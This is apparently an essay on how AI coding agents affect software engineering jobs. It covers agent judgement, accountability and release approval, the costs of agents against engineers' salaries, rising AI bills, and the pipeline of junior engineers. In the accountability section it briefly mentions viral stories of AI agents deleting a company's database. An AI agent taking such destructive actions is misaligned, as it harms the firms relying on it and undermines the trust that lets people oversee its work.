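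Agents have improved very fast at execution, as METR's time horizons show. Their judgement is worse, but it is improving too. In Epoch AI's trial on its own staff's work, which depends partly on judgement, the best Claude model's score rose sharply within a month, although OpenAI's didn't improve. That is hard to reconcile with the claim that capability isn't what limits the outer layers of the sandwich. But none of the six models in the later round met Epoch's employee standard on any task. Narayanan and Kapoor are probably right about the next year or two, but their case is much weaker over a decade.

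Accountability may last longer as a reason to keep engineers, because it doesn't depend on how good the agents are. An agent can't pay damages or go to prison. But customers harmed by a faulty release usually claim against the company, not the engineer who approved it. A company could therefore let agents release software unsupervised and pay for the occasional failure out of what it saved on salaries. That might be sensible for a calendar app, but regulators can require a named person to approve each software release for a pacemaker or a bank's payment system.

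Even then, the number of jobs depends on what approval involves, which is partly a political choice. If people have to understand every change they approve, firms will need many engineers. If they only have to show that the agents passed certain tests and had limited access to customers' data, one person could approve the work of hundreds of agents. Narayanan and Kapoor want law and professional norms to keep people in control, and point out that stories of agents deleting a company's database go viral because such carelessness is unusual. But firms under pressure from cheaper rivals will be tempted to choose the lighter kind of approval, especially if agents come to make fewer serious mistakes than people.

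### What an agent costs compared with an engineer

Most firms still spend very little on AI for each engineer. In *When AI Costs More Than the Engineer*, the venture capitalist Tunguz (2026) reports that the median company spends $137 a year on AI per engineer, while the top 1% of companies spend $89,000. Tunguz puts the cost of a senior engineer at $224,000 a year including benefits and overheads, or about $1,000 per working day. Anthropic reports that its business customers pay an average of $150 to $250 a month for each developer who uses Claude Code. Uber has capped its employees' spending at $1,500 a month, according to Rogelberg (2026) in *Tokens are getting cheaper, but companies are spending even more on AI*.

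| Whose spending | AI cost per engineer per year | Compared with a $224,000 engineer |
|---|---|---|
| Median company (Tunguz) | $137 | Less than 0.1% |
| Average Claude Code user at a business (Anthropic) | $1,800 to $3,000 | About 1% |
| Uber employee at the cap (Rogelberg) | $18,000 | 8% |
| Top 1% of companies (Tunguz) | $89,000 | 40% |
| Median OpenAI researcher, October 2026 | About $540,000 at list prices | About 240% |

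The last row assumes 225 working days at $2,400 a day. The comparison is rough because OpenAI doesn't pay list prices for its own models and its researchers cost far more than $224,000. Some researchers use much more than the median, and Udinmwen reports bills of up to $23,000 a day.

These figures measure what firms spend on AI to assist an engineer. The cost of an agent's working day is harder to find, but OpenAI's data for August give a rough minimum. The median researcher used over $600 of AI a day, and the top tenth used over $7,000 each, so the average was at least $940 (0.4 × 600 + 0.1 × 7,000). Agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour days per human working day, so an agent's eight-hour day cost at least $300 at list prices. That minimum is less than a third of what the senior engineer costs per day. In that time, an agent might do anywhere from no usable work to several days' worth.

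An AI agent can attempt a single coding task for less than a dollar. In *How 20 Vercel AI SDK tickets drove the agent cost gap*, Dolezal (2026) had two agents attempt the same 49 changes to a real open-source project. The estimated cost was $44.00 for Claude Code, or 90 cents per attempt, and $27.29 for OpenAI's Codex, or 56 cents per attempt. The larger tasks accounted for the entire difference. These figures cover every attempt, whether or not it succeeded, and Dolezal works for a company that sells tools for coding agents.

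If an engineer who costs $1,000 a day spends half an hour checking one of these changes, the check costs about $62, roughly 70 to 110 times as much as the attempt. At these prices, firms have much more to gain from agents whose work needs no checking than from cheaper agents. This gives them a strong commercial reason to remove the step that Narayanan and Kapoor expect to preserve jobs.

### Why AI bills rise as AI gets cheaper

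The price of a given level of AI ability is falling fast. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, tracked the lowest cost of reaching fixed scores on five benchmarks and found that it fell by 47% a quarter, or about 13-fold a year. For instance, the cost of scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science fell from 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents less than 18 months later.

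Prices fall fastest just after a model first reaches a given score, at 75-fold a year, and the decline slows to 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can charge extra for a new ability until competitors catch up. Agent work that costs $2,400 would cost about $185 a year later if prices fell 13-fold a year, or about $510 if they fell 4.7-fold.

The five benchmarks cover mathematics, science and games such as chess, so the price of software engineering may be falling at a different rate. One reader commented that real work also involves retries, checking and a person's approval, and that the total cost including these is probably falling much more slowly. Another pointed out that AI companies lose money, so their investors may be subsidizing some of the fall in prices.

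Bills have still risen. Rogelberg cites the consultancy Bain, which found that token prices halved between December 2024 and December 2025 while the number of tokens companies used grew by 450%. This implies that spending rose to 2.75 times its earlier level (5.5 × 0.5). Companies tend to switch to the newest model instead of running last year's for less, and they give it harder tasks that use more tokens. Running agents in teams also increases usage. Anthropic says a team can use about seven times as many tokens as a normal session.

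The typical developer's bill has grown in the same way. In mid-2025, Anthropic's *Manage costs effectively* put the average for Claude Code at $50 to $60 a month per developer, about a quarter of the 2026 figure. The research firm Gartner predicts that AI coding will cost more than the average developer's salary by 2028, according to *AI coding costs could top developer salaries by 2028* (Constantin, 2026). If the average bill kept growing nearly fourfold a year, it would pass $100,000 a year in about 2029, so Gartner's date looks a little early but not absurd. Spending caps like Uber's could easily delay this.

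Rising AI bills could help or hurt engineers. A firm that pays more for AI than for its engineers presumably thinks the combination is worth the money, and it has a reason to keep people who can direct the agents well. But if its budget is fixed, spending more on tokens leaves less for salaries. Bain expects companies eventually to spend 30% of their operating budgets on tokens and 70% on staff. If a firm that spent its whole budget on staff moved to that split without increasing its budget, it would have to cut its payroll by 30%. To avoid cuts, it would need to increase its budget by about 43% (1 ÷ 0.7 ≈ 1.43), and that growth again depends on demand.

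### Who replaces today's senior engineers?

If software continues to need experienced people, firms that stop hiring juniors are using up a supply they will need later. Another reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay objected that juniors learn the trade by executing, which agents now do, so in five years there may not be enough seniors to decide and deliver.

The shortage would probably build up more slowly than that. An industry with 1,000 experienced engineers, 5% of whom leave each year, needs 50 new juniors a year to stay the same size. If juniors take five years to become experienced, hiring only 40 a year would leave the number of experienced engineers unchanged for five years and reduce it by only 8%, to about 920, over the next ten. If the industry hired no juniors, the number would be 23% lower after ten years in total. The actual shortfall in employment of young workers in exposed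 jobs is about 19%, which is closer to the first case, a 20% cut in hiring.

Part of the decline in junior hiring may also reverse if interest rates fall. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* describes work by Iscenko and Millet (2026), who found that job postings in AI-exposed occupations began falling in 2022, before ChatGPT's release, and attributed the decline to rising interest rates.

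Employers have an incentive to leave training to somebody else. A firm that spends two years turning a graduate into a useful engineer may lose that person to a rival that offers more pay, so the industry can end up short of engineers even if each firm acts sensibly. AI might ease the problem by making juniors more worth hiring. The International Center for Law & Economics' *AI Productivity and Labor* (2026) reports that less experienced workers have gained disproportionately from AI in many studies, which should have that effect, yet firms have been hiring fewer juniors. A junior can also finish a task faster with AI without learning how to do it, and one who never tracks down a time-zone bug may not recognise a bad fix for one later.

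Whether the shortage matters depends on how good agents are by the mid-2030s. If they can do a senior engineer's job by then, firms will have avoided training people they didn't need. If they can't, firms will compete for a shrinking group of experienced engineers and pay them more. A firm that discovers its mistake in 2032 will find it hard to correct, because engineers with five years' experience by then must have started work by 2027.

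Mid-level engineers would become scarce first, since a beginner can reach that level in about two years. Their numbers could fall before 2030 even if agents took over no mid-level jobs. Pay would help distinguish the two causes, because a shortage of mid-level engineers should push their pay up, while replacement by agents should push it down.
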